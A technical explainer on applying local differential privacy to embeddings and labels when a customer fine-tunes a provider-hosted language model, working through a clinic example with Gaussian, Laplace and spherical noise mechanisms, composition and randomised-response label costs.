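# Local differential privacy for embeddings and labels when fine-tuning a model hosted by someone else

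## What the provider sees, and what local differential privacy promises

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples to make it better at one task. Companies that host large models sell this as a service, in which the customer supplies the examples and the provider does the training. Local differential privacy for embeddings and labels lets a customer use this service without handing over the examples. The customer runs the first layers of the model on its own machines, adds random noise to the resulting vectors, changes some of the labels at random, and uploads only the results. The customer calibrates the noise to set a mathematical limit on how much anyone can infer about the original text from the upload.

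Suppose a clinic wants a hosted model to sort patient messages into "urgent" and "routine". Its staff have already sorted 10,000 old messages. One reads "Chest pain since Tuesday, should I stop the new tablets?" and is labelled "urgent".

### One message through ordinary fine-tuning

In the ordinary service, the clinic uploads a file of messages and labels, and everything after that happens on the provider's machines. *PrivTune* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's interface, where customers upload JSON files and the company says it deletes user data within 30 days.

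Software first cuts the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model's first layer looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. Researchers ran many of the founding experiments on BERT, an early language model that is tiny by today's standards (about 110 million parameters). Each of its embeddings has 768 numbers. Later layers mix the vectors, so that the one for "pain" also depends on "chest" and "Tuesday". The model then reduces these vectors to a single vector for the message, either by averaging them or by keeping only the vector of a special marker token. A small final layer turns that vector into probabilities.

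Suppose the model gives the correct label, "urgent", a probability of 0.2. The loss, usually the negative logarithm of that probability, is then about 1.6. The provider's software computes the gradient, which lists how the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly, and adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The next time the model processes the same message, it might give "urgent" a probability of 0.3, for a loss of 1.2. Training repeats this over all 10,000 messages, usually for a few passes, or epochs.

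Split fine-tuning keeps the raw text from the provider. The clinic, as the customer, receives a copy of the first layers (the client part), the provider keeps the rest (the server part), and embeddings pass between them. *DP-Forward* (Du, Yue and colleagues, 2023) describes a training step that begins when the provider sends the customer the current client part. The customer runs a batch of messages through it, adds noise to the resulting embeddings, and returns them with their labels. The provider runs the server part on them, computes the loss and updates its layers. In Liu and colleagues' arrangement, the labels stay with the customer, so the customer and provider have to compute the gradients together.

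Without the noise, splitting the model provides very little privacy. A first-layer embedding is close to an entry in a lookup table that the provider owns. Du and colleagues recovered every token of their test sentences by searching for the nearest entry.

### The provider as adversary

The usual threat model, which Liu and colleagues spell out, assumes an "honest but curious" provider. It follows the protocol and trains the model the customer asked for, but it also tries to learn what the messages say or who wrote them. It knows the architecture and every weight of the client part, since it supplied them, and it sees everything the customer uploads. A defence that holds against this provider also holds against an eavesdropper on the connection or a thief who later breaks into the provider's servers, because neither gets more than the provider already has.

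Unlike most, Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know how the customer generates the noise, because the defender keeps the technique confidential. That assumption seems fragile, since the provider may well write the client software. Differential privacy does not need it. The bound holds even if the attacker knows the exact distribution of the noise and has any amount of side information about the patients, as long as the attacker does not know the particular random numbers that the clinic drew.

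### Four places for the noise

A customer can add noise to the text itself, to the embedding of each token, or to one embedding for the whole message. The customer can also leave the data unchanged and add noise to the gradients. These four options compare as follows for BERT and a message of 128 tokens.

| Where the noise goes | What the customer uploads | What receives noise | Who must be trusted with the raw text |
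|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The message with words swapped | Up to 128 words | Nobody outside the customer |
| Token embeddings | One noisy vector per token | 98,304 numbers | Nobody outside the customer |
| Sentence embedding | One noisy vector | 768 numbers | Nobody outside the customer |
| Gradients | Usually the raw messages | More than 110 million numbers | Whoever runs the training, usually the provider |

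Adding noise to the text is practical because the result is still text, which any fine-tuning service accepts, but it can also destroy the meaning. *Privacy-Preserving Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Large Language Model Services* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a word-by-word method at a moderate privacy setting turns "I would like to eat a burger" into "It rogate calhoun to drive 25 pulitzer".

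Of the options in the table, a single sentence embedding is attractive because it has so few numbers to protect, but the customer has to run almost the whole model to compute it. This is easy with BERT. In *Sanitizing Sentence Embeddings (and Labels) for Local Differential Privacy* (Du, Yue and colleagues, 2023), the server gives its users all of BERT and keeps only the final task layers. A company whose business is a large proprietary model has an obvious reason to refuse to share that much of it.

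The standard method for gradients is DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient to a maximum length, sums the gradients over a batch and adds noise to the sum. Whoever does the clipping sees the raw examples. A customer could in principle compute the gradients itself and add noise to each one before sending it, but it would need the full model. Du and colleagues also warn that adding noise to such a long vector may leave the trained model unusable at a similar privacy level.

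### Central and local differential privacy

The gradient method needs a trusted party because it provides *central* differential privacy, the original form of the idea, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. A curator holds everyone's raw data and releases only the output of a randomised procedure M. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

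Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

The output alone then gives little evidence of whether the dataset contained the chest-pain message or another in its place.

*Local* differential privacy (LDP) does away with the curator. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, in *What Can We Learn Privately?* (2008), studied this model, in which each data point goes through its own randomising procedure before anyone collects it. The inequality looks the same, but now it compares two single inputs X and X′:

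Pr[M(X) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ O] + δ, for any two inputs X and X′.

This condition is very strong because it applies to any X and X′. Even if X is the chest-pain message and X′ is a question about parking, the uploads they produce must look much alike.

In the simplest case, the clinic uploads only a one-bit label. With δ = 0 and ε = 1, it reports the true label with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73, and the wrong one otherwise. This is randomised response, a survey technique of Warner's that is decades older than the theory of local differential privacy. *Locally Differentially-Private Randomized Response for Discrete Distribution Learning* (2018) notes that it fits the local model. The ratio of 0.73 to 0.27 is e, the largest that ε = 1 permits. If the provider thought beforehand that a message had a 5% chance of being urgent, an upload marked "urgent" raises that to 12.5%. If it thought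 both labels equally likely, the same upload raises the chance from 50% to 73%.

The one-bit case also shows how much accuracy the local model loses. Suppose the provider wants only the share of urgent messages among the 10,000. A trusted curator working at ε = 1 can count them, add noise once, and typically be off by about a hundredth of a percentage point. With 10,000 separately randomised labels, the provider can only correct for the known rate at which labels are flipped, and the typical error is about one percentage point, some seventy times larger. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2018), in *Metric-based local differential privacy for statistical applications*, observe that LDP tends to become useful only on very large collections, which is why it caught on at companies like Apple and Google. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*,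 a draft for the US standards institute NIST, add that organisations do not typically use the local model for complex applications such as machine learning. Fine-tuning on noisy embeddings therefore looks unpromising from the start, because the task is hard, the data is high-dimensional, and there are a few thousand examples rather than data from millions of phones.

### Reading epsilon and delta

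Epsilon (ε), the privacy budget, limits how far an upload can shift the provider's odds between two possible inputs. The odds can change by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. The larger factor is enough to raise the provider's confidence in one input from 5% to 99.4%.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a good value of ε. Near and Darais report a consensus that ε of 1 or below gives strong protection in most cases. They add that many real deployments use values up to 20, and that experiments have found the upper end of that range does not always protect privacy, though much depends on the situation. In their sentence-embedding paper, Du and colleagues use a different convention for whole texts, calling privacy "strong" below 10 and "moderate" from 10 to 20. The formula alone hardly justifies calling a factor of 3,000 "strong". The bound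 describes the worst pair of inputs and the least favorable random noise, and real attacks may do much less well, but the case for strong privacy then rests mostly on experiments with attacks.

Delta is an allowance for failure, so a procedure that sends a message in the clear with probability δ and otherwise reveals nothing still satisfies the definition. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the common rule of setting δ well below one divided by the number of individuals. Du and colleagues use 0.00001 in *DP-Forward*. In the local setting each message has its own δ, so for the clinic's 10,000 messages that value would allow a roughly one-in-ten chance that at least one is sent unprotected. Gaussian noise, which *DP-Forward* uses, does not fail in this all-or-nothing way, but the (ε, δ) definition alone would allow it.

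### Sensitivity, post-processing and composition

How much noise a given ε requires depends on the *sensitivity* of the function whose output the customer is hiding: the largest distance between its outputs for two inputs that must look alike. In the local setting these can be any two messages. For a function f that turns a message into an embedding, the sensitivity is

Δ = max ‖f(X) − f(X′)‖ over all X and X′.

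We cannot determine this number from the transformer itself, because a slight change in the input can change an attention layer's output by an arbitrary amount. Du and colleagues therefore rescale every embedding to a fixed length C, so that any two embeddings are at most 2C apart, whatever the layers below did. The guarantee holds even if the provider ships a client part with layers rigged to make private details stand out, provided the customer rescales the embeddings and adds the noise with software it trusts.

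The scheme is workable because of a property called *post-processing*. Once the noisy embedding has left the clinic, no computation on it can weaken the guarantee, as long as the computation doesn't use the raw data again. The provider can train on the embedding for any number of epochs, store it, sell it, or attack it with methods that haven't been invented yet. But the condition about raw data can fail in ways that are easy to miss. For example, transformers contain residual connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. When Du and colleagues added noise after the first attention layer, they had to cut the residual connection there because it would have delivered the clean embeddings to the provider's side.

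Privacy losses from separate releases about the same input add up, which is called *composition*. If the clinic uploads a fresh noisy version of each message in each of three epochs, at ε = 4 a time, the simple sum is 12. Finer accounting methods give a lower total, and Du and colleagues use one. The clinic can instead freeze the client part, make one noisy embedding per message and reuse it. This keeps the total at 4, but the frozen layers cannot adapt to the task.

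### Metric LDP

Plain LDP has to hide the difference between chest pain and parking, and noise on that scale can easily hide everything the model was supposed to learn. *Metric LDP*, also written d-chi-privacy, relaxes the demand by letting the bound grow with the distance d between the two inputs:

Pr[M(X) ∈ O] ≤ e^(ε·d(X, X′)) · Pr[M(X′) ∈ O].

The idea became known through location data, where a phone might reveal roughly which district its owner is in while hiding the street. For text, the distance is usually measured between embeddings. With embeddings of length 1 and ε = 10, the odds for two messages at distance 0.1 differ by at most a factor of 2.7, while the odds for two on opposite sides of the space, at distance 2, can differ by a factor of up to 485 million.

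Alvim and colleagues report much better utility for the same level of privacy, but their ε is measured per unit of distance, so it isn't directly comparable to the ε in plain LDP. Multiplying ε by the largest possible distance gives the plain LDP guarantee. One of the two methods in the sentence-embedding paper by Du and colleagues measures distance as the angle between two vectors, which is at most π, so the paper's headline setting of ε = 10 corresponds to a plain LDP guarantee of about 31.

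Whether the relaxation is acceptable depends on what needs to stay secret. *Matching Under Metric Privacy* (2026) describes this kind of guarantee as protecting precise values while letting coarser information through, and notes that the choice of metric determines what is protected. A provider that sees the clinic's upload may be unable to distinguish "since Tuesday" from "since Wednesday" but still able to tell that the message is about the heart. In medical text, the coarse information is often the sensitive part. A patient asking about an HIV test probably cares much more about hiding the topic than the wording.

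### What one epsilon protects

An ε also means nothing until one knows what may change between X and X′. Papers in this field use at least three answers.

Some guarantees protect a single word or token. X and X′ are then the same message except for one token, which is a far easier difference to hide. Others protect the whole text, so X′ can be any message. *DP-Forward* (Du et al.) starts with a version of this in which the label is sent without noise, which is fine when the label is harmless but less so when it is revealing, such as "urgent". Protecting both the text and its label requires noise on both, and the two privacy budgets add. Protecting only the label does little if the text is sent without noise, since a decent model can usually infer the label from the text.

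These units are not interchangeable. A guarantee of ε = 1 per token amounts to ε = 128 for a whole message of 128 tokens, a bound too loose to be useful in practice. Near and Darais note that two guarantees with the same ε and δ but different units are not directly comparable, and they consider the unit in many ways more important than ε itself.

The clinic also has to consider the patient as a unit of privacy, which the text experiments mostly skip. *The Local Model*, a reference page from the open-source privacy project OpenDP, explains this with taxi trips. Protecting each trip can still reveal roughly how many trips a person took, and if one person may take ten, protecting the person needs ten times as much noise as protecting a trip. The same applies to a patient who wrote ten messages about the same illness. With ε = 4 per message, simply adding the values gives ε = 40 for that patient.

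### The customer as its own curator

LDP was developed for settings where each individual holds one record and trusts nobody. Du and colleagues assume such a setting, in which each user has a single text and a single label. The clinic, however, holds all 10,000 records, the patients wrote to it themselves, and the only concern is the provider. This matches the trust arrangement of central differential privacy. In Near and Darais's terms, the patients are the data subjects, the clinic is a curator they already trust, and the provider is an untrusted recipient of results.

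So the clinic can also use central methods, which need much less noise. It could fine-tune a model with openly available weights in-house, using DP-SGD. *DP-SelFT* (2026) assumes this setting. The data owner trains an open model locally, under an (ε, δ) guarantee, because its records must not leave the building and so cannot go to a provider's fine-tuning service. The guarantee protects patients from anyone who later queries the model or obtains its weights. If only clinic staff use the model, it is not obvious that the clinic needs the noise. The clinic could also generate artificial messages under a central guarantee and upload those.

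Central methods cannot let the provider's own model process individual real records unless the customer trusts the provider. Liu and colleagues note that downloading the full weights to train the model locally may violate restrictions on model ownership. The case for LDP on embeddings therefore depends on the hosted model outperforming any model the customer can run itself by enough to make up for the extra noise.

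At the usual settings, neither form protects a secret that many records share. Differential privacy hides individual records but deliberately preserves what they have in common, because that is what the model learns from. This mostly suits a clinic. But if a law firm's 10,000 documents all concern one undisclosed merger, a guarantee for each document does very little to hide the merger.

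## How noise is added to an embedding, and how much is needed

Suppose the clinic has computed a 768-number embedding of the chest-pain message and wants to upload it at ε = 8. The amount of noise needed depends on the sensitivity, so the clinic has to limit the sensitivity first.

### Giving every embedding the same length

Attention layers do not themselves limit how far an embedding can move when the input changes. They use the dot products of token vectors to decide how much each token draws on the others, and when the vectors are long, a small change in one can change these products a great deal. If an encoder's outputs can lie anywhere in space, replacing one sentence can move the embedding any distance, and no finite amount of noise gives the privacy guarantee at any ε (Meehan, Mrini and Chaudhuri, 2022, *Sentence-level Privacy for Document Embeddings*).

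The rescaling that Du and colleagues use in *DP-Forward* to limit the sensitivity has two versions. The customer can normalise the embedding f(X) or clip it:

normalise: g(X) = C · f(X) / ‖f(X)‖

clip: g(X) = f(X) / max(1, ‖f(X)‖ / C)

Here ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. For a matrix with one row per token, it is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Normalising gives every embedding length C, while clipping shortens only those longer than C. Either way, the sensitivity is Δ = 2C, the distance between two embeddings of length C that point in opposite directions.

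The value of C hardly matters after normalising, because the signal and the noise both grow in proportion to C. Du and colleagues use C = 1. Clipping is a little worse in this respect, because an embedding shorter than C keeps its length but receives the noise meant for length C.

### The classical Gaussian mechanism

The simplest mechanism adds an independent random number to each coordinate, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ:

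M(X) = g(X) + Z, with σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

For the clinic, Δ = 2 and δ = 0.00001. The square root is 4.84, so σ = 2 × 4.84 / 8, or about 1.21.

The proof of this formula covers only ε below 1. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Private Language Models via Truncated Laplacian Mechanism*, state the same formula for clipped word vectors, also with a sensitivity of 2C, and restrict it to ε ≤ 1. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, showed that for large ε and any δ of practical interest, σ must be at least Δ/√(2ε). This minimum falls more slowly than the 1/ε of the classical formula, so the formula gives too little noise when ε is large enough, and no better proof can remove the restriction entirely.

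For the clinic's δ, the formula starts to give too little noise between ε = 8 and ε = 9. At ε = 8 it gives slightly more than necessary. At ε = 10 it gives σ = 0.97 when the guarantee requires 1.00, which makes the true δ about 0.000023, more than twice the stated value. The error is small at ε = 10, but it grows with ε, and many text experiments use values well above 10.

### The exact Gaussian condition

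Balle and Wang replace the formula with an exact test. Their starting point is the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of how much more likely an upload y is under one message than under another:

L = ln( p(y | X) / p(y | X′) ).

When the noise is Gaussian and the two embeddings are a distance D apart, L itself follows a normal distribution, with mean η = D²/2σ² and variance 2η. The classical proof requires L to exceed ε with probability at most δ. That is stricter than the definition of differential privacy, because it counts the whole probability of the outputs where L exceeds ε, including the part that the definition's e^ε term already covers. Subtracting that part gives a condition that holds if and only if the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private:

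Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ.

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The condition has no closed-form solution for σ, but a simple numerical search can find the smallest σ that satisfies it.

With Δ = 2, ε = 8 and σ = 1.20, the first term is about 0.000036. This is more than three times δ, so on its own it fails the classical test. The second term is about 0.000026, and the difference is 0.00001, the δ the clinic wanted. At this ε, the exact σ is only slightly smaller than the classical 1.21. At ε = 1, it is 7.5 instead of 9.7, which means 41% less variance.

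*DP-Forward* extends the exact condition to matrices, for customers who upload one vector per token. Its noise has the form Z = U Z′ Vᵀ, where Z′ is a matrix of independent standard normal numbers, U mixes the rows of Z′ and V mixes its columns. The customer can choose U and V to give some tokens or dimensions more noise than others. An older matrix mechanism, MVG, also allowed this, but its noise grew with the number of entries in the matrix. For a text of 128 tokens at ε = 8, Du and colleagues report a variance above 100 million for MVG's noise, and models trained with that noise did no better than guessing.

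Under the exact condition, only the weakest noise matters. Let B be the largest ratio of distance to noise that the test above permits, which is about 1.67 at the clinic's settings. The mechanism satisfies the guarantee if and only if

s(U) · s(V) ≥ 2C / B,

where s is a matrix's smallest singular value, the least by which it stretches any vector. An attacker can always look in the direction with the least noise, so extra noise elsewhere does nothing for the formal guarantee. The number of tokens and dimensions does not appear at all. Making all the singular values equal gives the least total noise, and the analytic matrix Gaussian mechanism then reduces to Balle and Wang's, with the same σ for every entry. Du and colleagues used this version in their experiments, although later work on larger models returns to unequal noise, based on the importance of each token.

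### A signal of 1 under noise of 33

At σ = 1.2, each coordinate of the clinic's embedding receives noise of about 1.2. The coordinates are typically only about 0.036, because all 768 form a vector of length 1. The noise vector's length is about 1.2 × √768, or 33. If the clinic instead uploads 128 token vectors, normalised together as one matrix, the noise has length 376, while the signal still has length 1.

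This looks hopeless, but the total length of the noise is a poor guide to what a model can learn from it. The noise is spread evenly over 768 perpendicular directions, and a classifier only needs to read a few of them. Take a vector u of length 1. Then

u · M(X) = u · g(X) + a random number with standard deviation 1.2.

If u is the direction that separates urgent from routine messages, the noise in the other 767 directions does not affect the classifier. The classifier receives a signal between −1 and 1 with noise of 1.2, no matter how many dimensions the embedding has.

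The provider can estimate that direction from noisy data by averaging over many messages. Suppose the clinic has 5,000 messages of each kind, and the true average embeddings of the two groups are 1 apart. Averaging 5,000 noisy embeddings reduces the noise from 33 to about 0.47, and the difference between the two averages has noise of about 0.67. The measured difference therefore points mostly the right way, about 34 degrees from the true direction. Training by gradient descent is more complicated, but it also combines weak evidence from many examples.

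When the clinic later uses the model on a new message, it has to add noise to that message's embedding too, and averaging can't reduce this noise because the provider receives only one noisy copy. In the best case, every urgent message has the embedding u and every routine one has −u, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(1/1.2), or about 80%. If the two classes are equally common, no model can do better than 80% on single embeddings with this much noise, however much training data it has. If the embeddings instead lie at 0.5 and −0.5 along u, the probability falls to 66%.

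The same calculation measures privacy. If a provider thinks two messages equally likely, its best guess between them is right at most 80% of the time. For the two most different embeddings, the average privacy loss is about 1.4, which changes the odds by a factor of 4. ε = 8 allows a factor of nearly 3,000, but only very unlikely draws of the noise produce one that large. The Gaussian mechanism at ε = 8 is therefore much more private than its ε suggests, although this is not true of every mechanism with the same ε.

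*DP-Forward* reports 87% accuracy on film-review sentiment at ε = 8, which exceeds the 80% limit implied by its stated sensitivity of 2C and its use of noise on both training and test embeddings. The experiments most likely used a sensitivity of C. The paper elsewhere quotes noise of about 0.6 at this setting, which matches the standard deviation for a sensitivity of 1, and its appendix on token-level noise also sets the sensitivity to C. With σ = 0.6, the accuracy limit rises to 95%, but the actual guarantee is about ε = 19.

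The provider may also try to remove the noise. This is post-processing, so it cannot weaken the formal guarantee, but it can give the provider a closer estimate of the original embedding. Balle and Wang show that if the clean coordinates vary like independent normal variables with variance w², the best estimate is the noisy vector multiplied by w²/(w² + σ²). For the clinic, w² is about 1/768 and the factor is 0.0009, so the best estimate is close to the zero vector and barely more accurate than guessing zero. But real embeddings tend to cluster in far fewer than 768 directions, and a provider that knows these directions can do better. Training a model to handle the noise can also improve its accuracy on the private task. Before fine-tuning BERT on that task, Du and colleagues trained it further on Wikipedia text, making it predict hidden words from noisy embeddings. Accuracy improved by between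 half a point and two points.

### Planar Laplace noise

Gaussian noise always needs a δ above zero. In their sentence-embedding paper, Du and colleagues use two mechanisms with δ = 0, at the price of weakening the guarantee to metric LDP. One is planar Laplace noise, which researchers first used to blur locations on a map. In m dimensions, the probability density of the noise vector z is

p(z) ∝ exp(−ε‖z‖).

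(The paper prints the exponent without its minus sign, which would make larger noise ever more likely.)

To draw such a vector, the customer's software picks a direction and a length separately. For the direction, it draws m standard normal numbers and rescales the vector they form to length 1. It draws the length from a Gamma distribution with shape m and scale 1/ε. The length has this distribution because the noise density at distance r from the origin is proportional to e^(−εr) and the surface area of the sphere at that distance is proportional to r^(m−1), which makes the density of the length proportional to r^(m−1) · e^(−εr). The software adds the noise to an embedding of length 1 and rescales the result to length 1 again, which counts as post-processing.

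The guarantee follows from the triangle inequality. For any upload y, before the final rescaling, the ratio of its densities under two messages is

exp( ε · (‖y − g(X′)‖ − ‖y − g(X)‖) ) ≤ exp( ε · ‖g(X) − g(X′)‖ ).

This is metric LDP with Euclidean distance. Several word-replacement methods add the same noise to a word's vector and then release the nearest word in the vocabulary.

The average length of the noise is m/ε, so it grows in proportion to the dimension m, whereas the length of Gaussian noise grows only with the square root of the dimension. For a 768-dimensional embedding at ε = 10, the average is about 77. Meehan and colleagues argue that, for Laplace-type noise in general, limiting the embeddings to a bounded region makes finite noise possible, but the amount needed for a model like BERT is still untenable.

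### Drawing a replacement on the sphere

The second mechanism from the sentence-embedding paper skips the detour through the rest of space. It takes the clean embedding μ, a point on the unit sphere, and draws another point y on the same sphere with density

p(y) ∝ exp(−ε · arccos(μ · y)).

This is the Purkayastha distribution. The arccosine is the angle between the two vectors in radians, so a replacement is more likely the smaller its angle to the original. The constant in front is the same for every μ, so it cancels when comparing two messages. The triangle inequality for angles then gives metric LDP with angular distance.

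To draw y, the software first draws an angle θ with density proportional to sin^(m−2)(θ) · e^(−εθ). It then needs a random direction ξ at right angles to μ. It gets one by drawing a vector of standard normal numbers, subtracting the part that lies along μ and rescaling the rest to length 1. The replacement is

y = cos(θ) · μ + sin(θ) · ξ.

The sine term weakens the effect of the preference for small angles in high dimensions, because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to 90 degrees from any given point. The most likely angle satisfies tan θ = (m − 2)/ε. At ε = 10, this angle is 54 degrees in 16 dimensions and 89.3 degrees in 768, where a completely random vector would also lie within about two degrees of 90. Raising ε to 50 in 768 dimensions only lowers the angle to about 86 degrees. Du and colleagues found that, without dimension reduction, their models failed to learn at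 ε = 50.

### Converting a metric budget into plain LDP

At a metric ε of 10, the Purkayastha mechanism, which measures distance as an angle, gives a plain LDP ε of about 31. Planar Laplace noise gives 20 at the same setting, because two points on the unit sphere are at most 2 apart in a straight line. To get a plain ε of 8, a customer has to set the metric ε to 4 for planar Laplace or about 2.5 for Purkayastha.

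The sentence-embedding paper presents the two mechanisms' results side by side, but their guarantees use different distances. At a metric ε of 10 in 16 dimensions, planar Laplace noise turns the embedding by about 58 degrees and Purkayastha noise by about 54. Purkayastha's smaller turn comes with a looser guarantee for every pair of distinct messages, because that guarantee depends on the angle between two points on the sphere, which is always larger than the straight-line distance used for planar Laplace.

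Even after conversion, two mechanisms with the same plain ε can leak different amounts, because ε covers only the worst case. In *Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models*, Faustini, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue that ε has no intrinsic meaning and generally can't be used to compare variants. They recommend comparing mechanisms by how well actual attacks succeed against them. They compared Gaussian noise with a directional mechanism that, like the Purkayastha mechanism, perturbs a vector's angle, but they applied both to gradients rather than embeddings. Attacks that guess whether an example was in the training set hardly helped to distinguish the privacy levels, while attacks that reconstruct the text helped more. Each mechanism did better in some settings.

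### Reducing the dimension

Both metric mechanisms work less well in high dimensions, so Du and colleagues add one linear map before the noise and another after it. The first, M₁, shrinks the embedding from 768 numbers to as few as 16. The customer's software then normalises the short vector and applies the noise. The second map, M₂, expands the result back to 768 numbers so that the provider's layers can use it. Both maps start out random and are trained like other weights. M₂ acts only on data that already contains noise, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

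The effect is clearest in the noise along a single direction, which is the noise that limits a classifier. The figures below assume a plain LDP guarantee of 20 and embeddings of length 1.

| Dimensions | Gaussian (δ = 0.00001), one direction | Planar Laplace (δ = 0), one direction | Planar Laplace, total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 1.6 |
| 64 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 6.4 |
| 768 | 0.58 | 2.8 | 77 |

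The amount of Gaussian noise along one direction does not depend on the embedding's dimension. Planar Laplace noise along one direction grows with the square root of the dimension and is smaller than Gaussian noise only below about 30 dimensions. This fits the results in the two papers by Du and colleagues. With the metric mechanisms at ε = 10, accuracy rose from near chance at 768 dimensions to nearly the level without noise at 16. With Gaussian noise in *DP-Forward*, changing the dimension mostly moved accuracy by less than two points, and Du and colleagues kept the dimension at 768.

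The reduction also changes the metric guarantee. The mechanism now adds noise to M₁f(X), so the distance in the guarantee is between the reduced vectors. Du and colleagues correctly point out that their privacy proof does not depend on the dimension, but the proof does not cover distances in the original space. A random projection roughly preserves those distances, but a trained map won't necessarily do so. Training M₁ to move urgent and routine messages apart may discard most of what they have in common.

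Suppose two messages differ by an angle of 0.1 in the original space. At ε = 10, a guarantee on that space would limit the change in odds to a factor of 2.7. But if M₁ keeps mainly the direction in which the messages differ, their reduced vectors could end up on opposite sides of the sphere, where only the plain bound of ε = 31 applies. That bound uses the largest distance on the sphere, so it holds for any M₁, provided the software normalises after applying M₁. A customer with a trained M₁ should therefore rely on the plain bound and treat the metric guarantee as applying only to distances between the reduced vectors.

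### Fresh noise and reused noise

If the customer uploads each embedding again with fresh noise in every epoch, the privacy budgets add up. At a metric ε of 10, the plain guarantees of 20 and 31 become 60 and 94 after three epochs under basic composition.

With Gaussian noise, ε grows more slowly than the number of uploads. Three uploads at σ = 1.2 reveal as much as a single upload with noise √3 times smaller. If each upload has ε = 8, basic composition gives a total of ε = 24, but the exact condition gives about 16 at the original δ. To keep the total at ε = 8, the clinic would have to raise σ to about 2.1 for each upload.

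If the client part stays the same, uploading the embedding again with fresh noise gains nothing. The provider can average three copies with noise of 2.1 to get one with noise of 1.2, but a single upload at ε = 8 would have had the same noise. For planar Laplace noise, fresh uploads are worse, because splitting the budget three ways makes each noise vector three times as long and averaging shortens the noise only by a factor of √3. A model that sees the same noisy embedding in every epoch may start to memorise its noise, but the provider can counter this by adding more random noise in each pass.

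The only good reason to upload again is a change to the client part. Du and colleagues updated theirs during training because it improved accuracy. But updating layers that come before the noise requires the clean data, and they acknowledge that a provider without the raw text would have to freeze those layers. The alternatives they mention are a trusted party, which turns the method into central differential privacy, or secure aggregation, a cryptographic method with high overhead that reveals only the sum of many users' updates to the server.

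Training the client part on the clinic's messages breaks the formal guarantee as stated, even if the clinic computes the updates itself and keeps the client part private. The client part then depends on every message it has trained on, and all later uploads pass through it. Changing the chest-pain message would slightly change the embeddings of thousands of other messages, and the privacy budget for the chest-pain message's own uploads does not cover those changes. In practice the leak is probably tiny. The same applies to M₁. Freezing the client part, or training it only on public text, avoids the problem.

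### From tokens to whole texts

The calculations so far assume that the whole message is protected, but a customer may settle for protecting one token at a time. Suppose the client part is just the embedding table, and the clinic normalises each token's vector to length 1. Changing one token changes only one row of the matrix, by a distance of at most 2. Noise of σ = 1.2 per coordinate gives ε = 8 for that token, and every token keeps a full signal of length 1.

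This stops working one layer further up, because attention mixes the tokens, so one changed word can affect every row. Du and colleagues' second design adds noise just inside the first attention layer, after the linear maps that produce its inputs. A linear map stretches a vector by at most its largest singular value, so the sensitivity can still be computed there.

For a whole message of 128 tokens, multiplying ε by the number of tokens turns 8 into 1,024. The exact condition for Gaussian noise gives a lower figure, roughly 257, because the two matrices are at most 2√128, or about 23, apart. That is still far too large for a meaningful privacy guarantee. To bring the whole message down to ε = 8, the clinic would need √128 times as much noise, about 13.6 per coordinate, against token vectors of length 1. Normalising the whole matrix to length 1 has the same effect, because the noise stays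 at 1.2 per coordinate but each token vector shrinks to a length of about 0.09.

According to Du and colleagues, when planar Laplace noise is added to each token, the total ε for a text of n tokens is n times the ε per token, rather than growing with √n. Huang and colleagues conclude that protecting a sentence requires an extremely small budget per word. For example, dividing ε = 8 among 128 tokens leaves about 0.06 for each. Published work often uses much larger budgets, and *DP-Forward* notes that earlier methods with token-level metric guarantees needed values of ε as high as 175.

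Meehan and colleagues choose an intermediate unit of protection, the single sentence. The guarantee for two documents that differ in k sentences is then kε, which weakens as k grows. They regard this as useful as well as a drawback. If most sentences of a review are enthusiastic, the embedding can reveal the enthusiasm while revealing little about any one sentence. A patient's message to a clinic may have only two sentences, which makes it much harder to convey the overall content while protecting each sentence.

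## Randomising the labels: method, cost and limits

The clinic's upload pairs each noisy embedding with a label, which may also need noise. In their sentence-embedding paper, Du and colleagues treat label protection as optional and give a single bit for "positive" or "negative" as an example of a label that isn't sensitive. That is reasonable for film reviews, but an HIV test result is sensitive even though it is also a single bit.

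### Randomised response for any number of classes

With k possible labels, the customer's software reports the true label with probability

p = e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

and each of the other labels with probability 1 / (e^ε + k − 1). The true label is exactly e^ε times as likely as any particular false one, so the method satisfies the LDP inequality for any two labels, with δ = 0. This guarantee is called label LDP. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Differentially Private In-Context Learning*, use the same formula when a customer puts labelled examples into a prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. They randomise the labels but leave the example texts unchanged.

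With two labels, every report raises or lowers the provider's odds for a given label by the full factor e^ε. Gaussian noise rarely causes a shift as large as its budget allows, so a label budget of 3 should be taken more literally than an embedding budget of 3. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) supports this with an audit that estimates ε from an attacker's success at guessing labels. On synthetic data, its estimates for randomised response were close to the theoretical value.

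### The cost in training examples

For two classes, the formula gives these values:

| ε | True label kept (p) | Signal left (2p − 1) | Examples needed, compared with true labels | True labels that 10,000 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 17 times as many | 600 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 4.7 times | 2,100 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 1.7 times | 5,800 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.2 times | 8,200 |

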